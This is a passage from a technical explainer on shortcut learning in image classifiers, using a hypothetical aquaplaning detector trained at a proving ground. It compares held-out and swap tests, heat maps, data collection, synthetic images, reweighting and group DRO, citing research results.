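|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The first row matters if the 30 images come from only three drives. In the worst case, the classifier catches either every image from a drive or none, so the test amounts to three independent trials. In practice, the number of independent trials will usually be between 3 and 30.

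More images of the second proving ground would lower this limit, but only for that site. Both sites may have basins and lack lane markings. A classifier that has learned to treat missing lane markings as a sign of aquaplaning would then pass the test but still fail on a motorway. The engineers would also need safe images from the second site, because a classifier that always warns never misses aquaplaning.

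A poor result is also ambiguous, because the classifier may have relied on the old location or the new one may just look unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (Silva, Remer and colleagues, 2026) shows how several held-out tests can help separate these causes. The benchmark combines 84,835 images from seven Brazilian datasets, three from fixed traffic cameras and four from more varied settings, called the general domain. The classifiers had to decide whether a picture shows the front or rear of a vehicle, whether enough is visible to identify the model, and whether the colours are reliable.

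The table gives results for EfficientNetV2-S, one of the four networks tested. The figures are F1 scores averaged over the two classes of each task, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

| Test | Front or rear | Model identifiable | Colour reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All datasets in both training and test | 99.8% | 92.9% | 93.2% |
| Three datasets held out, both domains in training | 96.3% | 87.8% | 82.2% |
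| Trained on traffic cameras, tested on general domain | 99.2% | 69.4% | 75.6% |
| Trained on general domain, tested on traffic cameras | 76.4% | 75.9% | 74.1% |

The choice of test mattered more than the choice of network. Overall accuracy would have hidden much of the loss. When the network moved from traffic cameras to the general domain, its accuracy in classifying whether the model was identifiable was 96.8%, but its F1 score for the rare unsuitable images was only 47.5%. Aquaplaning would also be the rare class on real roads.

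Silva and colleagues attribute the losses in the second row to peculiarities of individual datasets, since both domains appear in training and testing. Their image counts help show whether the dataset could have served as a shortcut. In the general domain, one dataset contains only front views and another only rear views. Guessing the view from the dataset alone would be correct for 62% of the images in this domain, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common view. Rear views are the majority in all three traffic-camera datasets, so knowing the dataset wouldn't improve the guess. The network trained on the general domain lost more than 23 points on this task when tested on the other domain, while the one trained on traffic cameras lost less than one.

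That looks like a shortcut, although the general domain also has fewer than half as many images. The colour task doesn't fit the pattern. Knowing the dataset again improves a guess only in the general domain (61% against 51%), but the network's performance dropped by about the same amount in both directions. Unfamiliar lighting and sensors are a more likely explanation for that drop.

### Swapping the background

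A swap test changes the background of an image but keeps the signal. If the prediction changes, the classifier uses something about the background. This is more direct evidence than a test on a held-out location, because the same object appears in both pictures. The earlier classifier, which adds a score for spray to a score for place, would no longer give a warning if the Contidrom background in an aquaplaning image were replaced with a public road.

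The developer has to make sure that the editing itself doesn't cause the change in the classifier's output. To control for this, ImageNet-9 also includes images of objects pasted onto other backgrounds of the usual kind. The equivalent for the Contidrom would be to replace one stretch of the site with another.

A film of water is much harder to cut out of an image than an insect, because the tarmac shows through the water. An image-editing model can generate a wet motorway, but it may also change the depth of the water or the shape of the spray. It might be more reliable to change the physical scene by sticking removable lane markings beside a basin and driving through it at the same water depth and speed as before. If the warnings disappeared, the markings would be the likely cause. If the warnings continued, the classifier could still be using the colour or texture of the tarmac.

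Developers can use a simulator to change an object's surroundings without changing the object. *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance* (Sielemann, Barner and colleagues, Fraunhofer IOSB, 2025) describes six datasets of simulated images, each covering 82 kinds of German traffic sign. In three datasets, each sign stood in its most likely surroundings, such as the countryside for a wild animal warning. In the other three, the program chose urban or natural surroundings at random. Within each group, the datasets differed in how much the camera angle varied. Every dataset had 500 training and 600 test images per kind of sign.

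The researchers trained three networks on each dataset and tested them on both linked and random backgrounds. Networks trained with linked backgrounds were usually less accurate when the backgrounds became random, but never by more than about 0.1 percentage points. All accuracies were above 99%.

The loss was small because the signs were clearly visible and knowing whether the setting was urban or natural narrows down the 82 classes only a little. With two classes, as at the Contidrom, the location alone can be enough to predict the label.

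### Comparing predictions within one class

Even a classifier that ignores the location will warn more often at the proving ground than elsewhere, so the simpler check of comparing warning rates can't show whether a classifier relies on the location. Suppose a classifier looks only at the water and is right for 90% of the images in each class. In the first example, it gives a warning for 280 of the 400 proving-ground images (70%) and 60 of the 600 public-road images (10%). The rates differ because most of the proving-ground images really do show aquaplaning.

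The dependence disappears when we compare only images with the same label. Among the safe images, the classifier gives a false alarm for 10 of 100 at the proving ground and 60 of 600 on public roads, which is 10% in both places.

Reimers, Runge and Denzler, in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), turn this comparison into a general test. Let X be the feature in question, here the location, P the classifier's prediction and L the label. They consider X relevant if

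X ⊥̸ P | L,

that is, if the feature and the prediction are still dependent once the label is known. Their argument uses a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach: if two variables are dependent, either one causes the other or something else causes both. In their model, the label is the only possible common cause, and comparing images with the same label removes its influence. The prediction can't cause the feature, because the network computes it afterwards. The only remaining possibility is that the feature influences the prediction.

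They demonstrated the test on noisy images of a box or a cross. Seven small patterns occur in every box and never in a cross, and the network could detect only one of them. The presence of each pattern was almost perfectly correlated with the network's output, with r² between 0.978 and 1. To control for the label, they used partial correlation, which in this case amounts to subtracting the class average from each variable and correlating what is left. The pattern that the network really used then had a p-value of 0.000 to three decimals, while the other six had values from 0.384 to 0.980. (A p-value is the probability of seeing at least this much dependence by chance if there is none.)

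The test needs only the predictions, labels and feature values, so a developer can apply it to a purchased classifier without seeing its weights. For complicated relationships, Reimers and colleagues replace partial correlation with a test that also detects nonlinear dependence. They applied it to a network that recognises 80 kinds of object in COCO. An object's vertical position was relevant for 51 kinds and its horizontal position for only 10, as expected given that the training had included mirrored images. The group later used such tests to look for bias variables in skin-lesion classifiers. A measure of this dependence can also serve as a penalty during training.

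However, the test has no power if each class comes from only one location. The location is then constant within each class, and a constant is independent of everything, so the test will find nothing even if the classifier relies heavily on the location. The aquaplaning images all come from the Contidrom, so the test has no power on them. The safe images come from two kinds of place, so the engineers could run the test on those, but they would learn more directly about false alarms than about missed warnings.

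Testers should check the classifier's scores as well as its yes-or-no answers. The classifier that adds points for the place gives a safe wet image 2 points at the Contidrom and 0 on a public road. Both scores are below the threshold, so the answers are the same and the location's effect shows only in the scores.

A positive result can still mislead if the amount of water differs between places within the same class. If the safe Contidrom images show soaked tarmac and most of the safe public roads are dry, a classifier that detects spray and ignores the location will still give higher scores at the Contidrom, because water as well as the label links the location to the score. The engineers would have to compare images with the same depth of water, which they can set in a basin but would have to measure on a road.

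A test on too few images can miss a classifier's reliance on the location. Reimers and colleagues tested whether a bird classifier used the yellow patch near the eye or the white throat to distinguish two sparrows. They found no dependence on either feature and concluded that neither mattered, but they had only 120 images. Suppose an aquaplaning detector misses 1 of 30 images at one proving ground and 4 of 30 at another. Fisher's exact test, the standard test for such small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.35. A developer would have no good evidence that the location matters, even if the true miss rates were 3% and 13%.

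### What heat maps can and cannot show

A heat map colours the parts of an image that influenced a prediction most. Some heat-map methods calculate how the output would respond to small changes in the pixels or in the network's intermediate values. Others hide parts of the image and measure how the prediction changes. Developers often take a map centred on the object as a sign of a sound classifier and a map centred on the background as a sign of a shortcut.

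Such maps sometimes reveal an obvious problem. Erukude and colleagues describe a study of networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The highlighted areas lay over the lungs in only a few cases, and some overlapped with text printed on the image. A map that highlights a crash barrier would be a similar reason to investigate an aquaplaning detector.

Sielemann and colleagues tested the usual interpretation on their traffic signs. They used two common methods, Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM, to measure what share of the positive influence fell on the sign. The share was lower for networks trained on linked backgrounds in eight of nine comparisons with Kernel SHAP and seven of nine with Grad-CAM, so focus on the background tended to increase when the background was informative.

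But the differences were too small and inconsistent to diagnose a single network. These are the shares for two networks trained with a fixed frontal camera.

| Network | Method | Random backgrounds in training | Linked backgrounds in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | Kernel SHAP | 65.9% | 63.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Small | Grad-CAM | 54.7% | 58.7% |
| ResNet-50 | Kernel SHAP | 74.2% | 73.1% |
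| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 91.9% | 90.4% |

For ConvNeXt-Small, the two methods give opposite results about which version focused more on the background. By either method, the ResNet trained on linked backgrounds focused more on the sign than the ConvNeXt trained on random ones. If a developer required a minimum share of focus on the sign, and set it between the shares of these two networks, they would wrongly reject the ConvNeXt and keep the ResNet.

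The task also affected the maps. When the researchers trained networks on signs of a single shape, the share on the sign rose by 3 to 8 percentage points, more than any difference that linked backgrounds made with Kernel SHAP. They suggest that a network needs the area around a sign to recognise its outline, which is useful only if the shapes differ. A network that uses the background can therefore be using it to recognise the object.

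Sielemann and colleagues conclude that attention to the background isn't necessarily a fault. Networks trained on linked backgrounds were consistently more accurate when tested on linked backgrounds, but by no more than about 0.04 points. These results are good evidence against judging a classifier by its heat maps alone. They are weaker evidence of how the maps would look for a classifier with a dangerous shortcut, because none of these networks had one.

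A heat map also shows where the important pixels are, but not which of their properties matters. Reimers and colleagues point out that it cannot show whether a region's colour or its size matters, and that each map explains only one image. They also cite a finding that networks with random weights can produce maps much like those of trained networks.

Even the most reassuring map for an aquaplaning camera, one that highlights the road beside the tyre, would not show whether the detector had learned to recognise water or the surface of the Contidrom. The highlighted area contains the water, the tarmac under it and perhaps a lane marking. To tell these apart, the engineers would have to photograph the same stretch of road with different depths of water, and the same depth of water on different roads.

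## What can be changed in the data?

If the location predicts the label because of where people took the photographs, the most direct remedy is to take different photographs. Developers can also edit or generate images when taking a photograph would be too dangerous. But every edit relies on an assumption about which pixels show the water and may leave traces that become a new shortcut.

### Filling the cells

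Suppose Continental's engineers can collect 1,000 images, 300 of which will show aquaplaning, and that heavy spray appears in 90% of aquaplaning images and 10% of safe ones, wherever the engineers take them. In the worst dataset they could collect, each location has images of only one class.

| No overlap | Proving ground | Public road |
|---|---|---|
| Aquaplaning | 300 | 0 |
| Safe | 0 | 700 |

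The location gives the right label for every training image, so a classifier can ignore the spray. The engineers can reduce this problem by also photographing dry and merely wet tarmac at the proving ground.

| Safe images at both places | Proving ground | Public road |
|---|---|---|
| Aquaplaning | 300 | 0 |
| Safe | 350 | 350 |

More than half of the images from the proving ground are now safe, so the place alone no longer proves danger. The shortcut remains, however, because every image from a public road is still safe. A developer might miss this by checking only how well the place alone predicts the label, which is now no better than always answering "safe". A classifier that warns whenever it detects spray is right for 900 images, while one that warns only about spray at the proving ground is right for 935, because it avoids 35 false alarms on public roads. But the second classifier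 will never warn a driver on a public road.

Only images in the fourth cell remove this advantage.

| All four cells filled | Proving ground | Public road |
|---|---|---|
| Aquaplaning | 150 | 150 |
| Safe | 350 | 350 |

Aquaplaning now makes up 30% of the images in both places, so the location gives no information about aquaplaning beyond what the spray gives. A smaller number of public-road aquaplaning images also helps. If the engineers replaced proving-ground aquaplaning images with public-road ones, the most accurate rule would start to warn about spray on public roads once there were 39 public-road aquaplaning images.

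Someone should check the label of each image in a nearly empty cell. *Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Duboudin, Dellandréa and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in common image datasets are wrong. At that rate, about 12 of the 350 safe public-road images would be mislabelled "aquaplaning".

The engineers can't make drivers aquaplane in traffic, but they could flood a closed road. They could also collect cases that happen anyway. Hartmann and colleagues describe cars that already send data about rain and wiper use to a server. A car could also send its mirror-camera images whenever its tyre sensor detected a wedge of water, though people would still have to check the labels.

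Garcea, Morra and Lamberti (2021), in *On the Use of Causal Models to Build Better Datasets*, recommend drawing a causal graph of the collection process before training. In their graph for a wet-road detector, the camera site, time of day and season all influence whether water is present and how the image looks. They mention stratified sampling as one remedy, which here would mean fixing the number of wet and dry images for each site, time and season. For aquaplaning, the engineers could do this at the proving ground, but not on open roads.

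### What to photograph next

Hartmann and colleagues expect the biggest improvement to come from aquaplaning images with more varied road surfaces, disturbances and lighting. They had not tested this, but the reasoning is sound. If some aquaplaning images come from a second proving ground with different asphalt, the grain of the Contidrom's tarmac no longer appears in all of them. It then becomes a weaker clue to the label, and adding a third site weakens it further.

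Adding more sites does not help with features that proving grounds share, such as missing lane markings, so the engineers would have to vary these deliberately. They could toss a coin before every run in both classes, merely wet and aquaplaning, to decide whether to add removable markings. They should also photograph both classes under every kind of lighting, because extra aquaplaning runs at dusk would otherwise make dusk a predictor of aquaplaning.

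On a fixed budget, an empty cell comes first. Within a cell, the engineers have to choose between more images of the same set-up and a new surface, site or day. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the best number of images per set-up as

n = √[(C / c) · (1 − ρ) / ρ],

where C is the cost of a new set-up, c is the cost of one more image, and ρ is the correlation between images from the same set-up. If a new set-up costs as much as 100 images and ρ is 0.5, the best number is 10.

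Under the same theory, m set-ups with n images each are worth mn / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent images. With a budget that would pay for 1,000 images, the engineers could photograph nine set-ups 10 times each, which is worth about 16 independent images. Five set-ups with 100 images each would use the whole budget but be worth only about 10. The formula is meant for estimating an average, such as a detection rate, so it is only a rough guide for training data.

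It may be better to spend more of the budget on difficult locations than on easy ones. Sutter and colleagues found that training on all their roadside cameras instead of half of them raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on low-quality cameras and 1.8 points on high-quality ones. Accuracy was still lower on the low-quality cameras (74.1% against 85.5%). Leaving the low-quality cameras out would have improved the average score, but New York's road authority has to use them too.

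### Cropping and recolouring

Cropping works if the signal and the background are in different parts of the picture. Sutter and colleagues cut off the top 20% of every image, a strip that often contained sky, distant scenery or printed text such as the camera's location. For Continental, a crop can remove the horizon and buildings, but not the tarmac beneath the water. Cropping can also add a shortcut if images of one class must be enlarged more than images of the other, because resizing leaves traces.

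Colour augmentation randomly changes the brightness, contrast or colour of training images and keeps their labels. This makes the grey of the Contidrom less useful as a clue, but it relies on the assumption that colour and brightness carry no real information about the label. That is only partly true of roads, which usually look darker when wet. In the New York study, the people labelling poor images relied partly on slight differences in how dark the pavement looked. The network that Sutter and colleagues selected was nevertheless trained with random brightness and contrast changes, so moderate changes need not do much harm.

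Texture augmentation, such as blurring or adding grain, has a similar drawback. It can hide the surface of the tarmac, but spray is also a fine texture, so a strong blur could remove both. Changing colour or texture also won't add the lane markings that a proving ground lacks. Developers should apply the same random changes to every cell, because if they recoloured only the aquaplaning images, odd colours would become a sign of aquaplaning.

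### Replacing the background

Background replacement cuts out the part of the image that determines the label and pastes it into another scene, so that part must have an outline. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) builds on this idea by using a record of which pixels came from the target object to steer training away from the background. A film of water on tarmac has no clear outline, so no such record can be right for it. Spray in front of a car door would be easier to cut out, although it is partly transparent.

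The edges of a pasted region can also become a shortcut. If only aquaplaning images contain these edges, a classifier can learn to recognise them, so the engineers would have to paste safe scenes in the same way.

Li, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, generate new training images from the regions that a classifier wrongly focuses on. They report that classifiers then relied less on misleading features in three datasets from different fields. But the method must first identify those regions, which is difficult when the water and the tarmac are in the same place.

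### Simulated roads

A simulator calculates an image from a three-dimensional model, so a developer can change the water without changing the road. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) used the driving simulator CARLA to produce images of the same scenes in clear weather, rain, fog and darkness. The images did not look very realistic, so the researchers passed them through a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. This improved the appearance of wet roads.

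Fuad and Qian (2026), in *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery*, simulated flooded streets in the game engine Unreal Engine 5. Their first set had about 1.7 million images, which combined nine water depths from 0 to 40 cm with seven types of vehicle and four weather or lighting conditions. A second set of about 1.1 million showed several vehicles at once. They trained a version of Llama 3.2 to estimate the depth from an image together with the vehicle's tyre height and ground clearance.

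Adding the second set to the training data reduced the average error on simulated test images from 5.65 cm to 0.40 cm. Fuad and Qian also report 98.62% accuracy on real images for one version of the model. This is encouraging evidence that a model trained on simulated water can work on real roads. But they measured how far still water reaches up a vehicle, not the spray from a tyre at speed. A simulator for aquaplaning would have to calculate that spray correctly, or the classifier would learn the wrong signal.

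The researchers had images for every combination of their variables, but the variables were still not independent. In the first set, 45% of the images of saloon cars showed 10 cm of water, compared with only 23% of the images of buses, trailers and vans. The type of vehicle therefore gives some information about the depth, unless the researchers balanced the images they selected for training.

The rendering style could also become a shortcut. Fuad and Qian compared 600 images from each simulated set with 600 real flood photographs, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic D, which is the largest difference, over all cut-offs, between the shares of real and simulated images below the cut-off. With equal numbers of real and simulated images, the best single cut-off identifies the source correctly with probability (1 + D)/2.

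| Property of the whole image | First simulated set against real | Second simulated set against real |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 72% | 65% |
| Colour saturation | 72% | 58% |
| Contrast | 62% | 66% |

Guessing would give 50%. A neural network could combine these properties with many others. The second set was closer to the real photographs in brightness and colour but further from them in contrast. The depth model could not use the style as a shortcut, because all its training images, whatever the depth, were simulated. For Continental, the style would be a shortcut if the images of aquaplaning on public roads were the only ones that came from a simulator.

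Training on simulated images alone may not be enough. *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane* (2026) describes a roadside camera system trained first on CARLA images and then on real ones, and reports that the second stage was essential for high accuracy. Continental would face a dilemma because its real images still have an empty cell.

### When "generated" predicts the label

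An image generator could fill the empty cell more cheaply than a simulator, but *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) points out that generators reproduce misleading correlations from their training data. A generator trained on Continental's images and prompted for aquaplaning would probably show it at the Contidrom. A ready-made generator has been trained on images of many more roads, but *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that it can also rely on learned correlations, so even a small edit may change other things in the image.

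Suppose the generator nevertheless produces 150 convincing images of aquaplaning on public roads.

| | Real, proving ground | Real, public road | Generated, public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquaplaning | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Safe | 350 | 350 | 0 |

If we ignore the source of the images, all four cells contain images and the location is independent of the label. But a classifier that can recognise generated images can learn that real public roads are safe and generated ones are dangerous, and every road it sees in use is real.

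*From Fake to Real* (Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer, 2023) proves that no choice of generated images completely removes this problem if the real data are biased and the generated images differ from the real ones, because adding generated images doesn't change the proportions among the real ones. If safe public roads were generated as well, the fact that an image was generated would no longer prove danger, but a real image of a public road would still prove safety.

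They tested several ways of combining the two sources on SpuCo Animals, a dataset of dogs and birds in which at least 95% of each class appears against its usual background. They removed images to raise this share to as much as 99.9%, and generated new images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows worst-group accuracy on real test images, averaged over the shares tested.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy |
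|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% |
| Generated only, balanced | 51.2% |
| Real and a balanced generated set, mixed | 48.9% |
| Real, with generated images filling up the rare cells | 59.5% |
| Real first, then generated | 59.6% |
| Generated first, then real | 72.6% |

All the combinations beat real images alone, so generated images can help even when they create a new shortcut. But the network trained on real images mixed with a balanced generated set had a worst-group accuracy of 80.7% on generated test images and 48.9% on real ones. It had apparently learned the balanced rule mainly for generated images.

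Training on generated images first and real ones afterwards avoids showing the network both sources at once. Qraitem and colleagues acknowledge that the network may relearn the original bias in the second stage. Their rare cells were very small but not empty, so a network trained on Continental's real images might lose more of what it learned in the first stage.

### Training without counterexamples

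Duboudin and colleagues attempted the harder case, in which no training image contradicts the shortcut. They argue that the true signal is still present in the biased images, and that a network would learn it if something hid the shortcut. Their method, Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation, works as follows:

1. A first classifier trains in the usual way and learns the shortcut.
2. An encoder learns to describe everything in the image except what the first classifier uses. A decoder learns to rebuild the image from this description and the first classifier's features.
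3. The decoder also produces an altered image that keeps the encoder's description but makes a final classifier as uncertain as possible.
4. The final classifier trains on both the original and the altered images.

The measure of uncertainty is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the classifier's probability for class i. It is highest when all classes are equally probable. Ideally, the altered image no longer contains the shortcut, so the classifier has to use other features.

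The first three datasets below are artificial and contain no counterexamples. In their test sets, every image has the same averaged colour or patch. The fourth, BAR, contains photographs of six activities, such as climbing, usually against typical backgrounds. The last column gives the accuracy of ordinary training on the original images, without an added shortcut.

| Shortcut in training | Ordinary training | Entropic method | No added shortcut |
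|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a digit | 18.8% | 97.3% | 99.4% |
| Colour of a patch in the corner of a photograph | 10.3% | 78.9% | 77.4% |
| Position of a patch on a photograph | 10.0% | 75.6% | 77.4% |
| Typical background of an activity (BAR) | 49.1% | 54.4% | – |

The result for digits is the most relevant to roads, because a digit's colour and shape occupy the same pixels, as tarmac and water do. But on BAR, the method gained only about five points and did no better than an earlier method that looks for counterexamples.

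The final classifier also still uses the shortcut. With coloured patches, it scored 93.8% when the colour matched the class and 78.9% when the colour was neutral. On a public road, the location cue would point to "safe" rather than being neutral, and Duboudin and colleagues did not test a misleading cue like this on their artificial datasets. Their method also doesn't separate shortcuts from real signals, so if the first classifier had learned to use some of the spray, the altered images would hide that spray too.

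In more recent work, a teacher, which can be a person or another model, decides what counts as signal. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) starts with a trained classifier and uses a diffusion model to edit each image until the classifier changes its answer. If the true signal is still there, the teacher gives the edited image its original label and adds it to the training set. For example, the diffusion model might change the classifier's answer from a warning to "safe" by painting lane markings beside a spraying tyre. A person would still label the image "aquaplaning", so it would supply a combination of label and location that was missing from the training set.

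The test by Bender and colleagues that comes closest to a location problem uses Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. The classifier has to detect cancer, but differences in scanners and staining reveal the hospital. The researchers selected 1,000 images in which hospital and label were strongly linked, with a correlation setting of 0.96, where 1 would leave the rare combinations of hospital and label empty. Changing images to target the classifier's errors raised accuracy, averaged over the four combinations, from 55.3% to 78.7%. Random changes made with a diffusion model left it at 55.3%, so the gain came from the targeting. A training penalty that used the correct group labels did slightly better, at 81.3%.

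The method also still worked when the rare cells were empty in two artificially biased datasets, one of squares and one of faces. Bender and colleagues claim that no existing method could handle this case, although Duboudin and colleagues had already done so on their own artificial images. Neither group tested empty cells when the shortcut was a real location.

The result also depends heavily on the teacher. In most experiments, the teacher was another network trained on data without the misleading link. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) describes such a model for Camelyon17, trained on the full dataset, where hospital and label are not correlated. If Continental had an equivalent model for aquaplaning, it would already have the detector it wants. A person could be the teacher, and this worked on the squares. But it is much harder to judge from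 a generated picture whether a tyre is close to floating than to judge the brightness of a square.

The generator matters just as much. When Bender and colleagues produced the edited images in three other ways, accuracy on Camelyon17 was between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than before. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) also identifies the speed and quality of generation as a bottleneck for this approach. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) notes that some fast methods change linked properties, such as hair colour and gender, together. On a road, such a method might remove the water when it adds the lane markings.

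### Synthetic or real images?

Generated images of bad weather on roads can already look convincing. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) added fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 car-camera photographs from clear days. For most conditions, a jury of AI models that can process images accepted pictures from the best generative editors as realistic at least as often as real photographs of bad weather. But a picture can pass this test and still contain traces of editing that a classifier would learn, and the study did not test aquaplaning.

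*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) found that real images retrieved from existing collections trained classifiers better than generated ones. This was partly because the generator left traces in its images, and even small amounts of these reduced accuracy in distinguishing types of aircraft. The generated images also got details wrong, such as the arrangement of an aeroplane's engines. Distinguishing ordinary spray from the spray just before a tyre floats probably depends on similarly fine details.

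Suitable real images are hard to find. Malone and colleagues note that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory published years of research on detecting water hazards without releasing a dataset. A later collection of 985 puddle images became a standard benchmark but is now very hard to obtain.

If Continental can get a few real images of aquaplaning on public roads, it should probably keep some for testing. Qraitem and colleagues, Duboudin and colleagues, and Bender and colleagues could measure whether their methods worked because they had test images without the training bias. Without such images, Continental could generate thousands of images of flooded motorways and still not know whether the classifier had learned to recognise water or the generator's style.

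## Do reweighting and group-based training solve it?

If Continental had a few real images of aquaplaning on public roads, it could make them count for more during training. Several methods do this, and in some experiments they raise worst-group accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. But they only change how much existing images count, so they can't replace images that nobody has taken. The developer also needs images from the rarest cell to choose the training settings.

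### A weight for each cell

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images, only ten of which show aquaplaning on a public road.

| Cell | Images | Weight | Images × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquaplaning, proving ground | 190 | 0.28 | 54 |
| Aquaplaning, public road | 10 | 14.6 | 146 |
| Safe, proving ground | 80 | 2.7 | 216 |
| Safe, public road | 720 | 0.81 | 584 |

The weights come from comparing the distribution the developer has with the one the developer wants. Let P(L, B) be the share of training images with label L and location B. The developer wants a distribution Q with the same share of each label and each location, but with the two independent:

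Q(L, B) = P(L) P(B).

The images within each cell stay the same. The average loss under Q is therefore

Σ P(L) P(B) · loss(L, B) = Σ P(L, B) · w(L, B) · loss(L, B),

where loss(L, B) is the average loss in a cell and

w(L, B) = P(L) P(B) / P(L, B).

A program that multiplies each image's loss by w therefore trains as if it had drawn the images from Q. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) states the same principle for weights of any kind. In the example, 20% of the images show aquaplaning, 73% show public roads and 1% show both, so the weight for aquaplaning on a public road is 0.20 × 0.73 / 0.01 = 14.6. After weighting, aquaplaning makes up 20% of the total weight in each place.

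This can reverse the classifier's decisions. Suppose again that heavy spray appears in 90% of aquaplaning images and 10% of safe ones. Among the public-road images with spray, 9 show aquaplaning and 72 are safe, so the probability of aquaplaning is 11%. The weights change these counts to 131 and 58, which raises the probability to 69%, the same as at the proving ground.

The price is that the result depends heavily on ten images, which now carry 73% of the weight of their class. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². For the 200 aquaplaning images, it is

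200² / (190 × 0.284² + 10 × 14.6²) ≈ 19.

The 200 images therefore give about as much information as 19 equally weighted ones. If all ten public-road images show the same flooded underpass, the classifier may learn to recognise the underpass.

The weights make the location independent of the label, but not necessarily of the amount of spray. If aquaplaning produces heavier spray in a basin than on a road, the location still gives some information about how much spray there is.

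Developers often give all four cells the same total weight instead. This also makes location and label independent, but it raises aquaplaning's share of the weighted data from 20% to 50%, so the classifier will warn more readily.

If a cell is empty, P(L, B) is zero and the weight is undefined. No other weight would help, because there is no image to apply it to. Continental's actual training set has an empty cell, so reweighting could help only after the engineers had added at least a few images to that cell.

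### Weighting images or discarding them

Weighting images may have little effect on a neural network that can fit every training image, because the loss is then close to zero in every cell. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) note in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that weighting or repeating images leaves the maximum-margin classifier unchanged. Developers therefore combine weighting with regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit the training images, for example by penalising large network weights or stopping training early.

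Discarding images is a cruder way to balance the cells, but it does change the maximum-margin classifier. In the example above, the developer would keep ten images from each cell and discard the other 960. This works surprisingly well on Waterbirds. The smallest cell there, waterbirds on land, has 56 training images, so a balanced set contains only 224 of the original 4,795. Idrissi and colleagues trained networks on such sets and reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 85.5% for ordinary training on all the images. The networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so they did not have to learn to recognise birds from 224 images alone.

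The geometric skew offers one explanation, because discarding most of the images in a large cell also discards most of its borderline ones. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves a related result, that discarding data to balance the groups lowers a support vector machine's error in the worst group if the features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common.

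Discarding also makes regularisation less important. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only weakly regularised networks, worst-group accuracy, averaged over four datasets, fell by 12 points with weighting but only 1.5 with discarding.

### Training on the worst cell

Weights based on the size of a cell do not take into account how difficult its images are. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts the weights during training according to the classifier's losses. Its objective is to make the largest average loss in any cell as small as possible:

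min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, n_g is the number of images in cell g, and the sum adds up the loss ℓ for each image xᵢ with label yᵢ in that cell. The algorithm by Sagawa and colleagues works as follows:

1. Give every cell the same weight q.
2. Draw an image from one of the cells and calculate its loss.
3. Multiply that cell's weight by e^(ηℓ), where η controls the speed of the adjustment, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
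4. Change the network slightly to reduce the loss, with a step proportional to the cell's weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the loss is 2 for aquaplaning images from public roads, 0.3 for safe images from the proving ground, 0.1 for aquaplaning images from the proving ground, and 0.05 for safe images from public roads. If η is 0.5 and the losses stay the same, the weight of the cell with the highest loss rises from 25% to 46% after one draw from each cell, and to 68% after two.

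Group DRO has the same weakness as fixed weights if the network fits every training image. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits used here to train networks to recognise blond hair, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can use a person's sex as a shortcut. With standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both reached 100% accuracy on the training images and a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on the test images. Sagawa and colleagues then made the penalty on large network weights 1,000 times stronger. Worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO but fell to 37.8% with ordinary training. When a network can't fit every training image, ordinary training leaves it making errors on the rare ones.

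After more careful tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% when each cell had the same total weight, and 91.4% with group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Balancing the cells therefore produced most of the improvement, and adjusting the weights during training added the rest.

A low training loss on ten images is weak evidence of a low loss on new images from the same cell. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each cell's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the cell and the developer chooses C. With C = 1, this adds 0.32 for a cell with 10 images and 0.04 for one with 720. On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

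Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, notes that group DRO needs a group label for every training image and can overfit small groups. Continental could easily supply the labels because it knows where it took its pictures. But a cell with no images has no average loss. A program that skipped that cell would train on the other three. The earlier classifier, which adds a score for the place to a score for the spray, already gets all three right.

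### Retraining only the last layer

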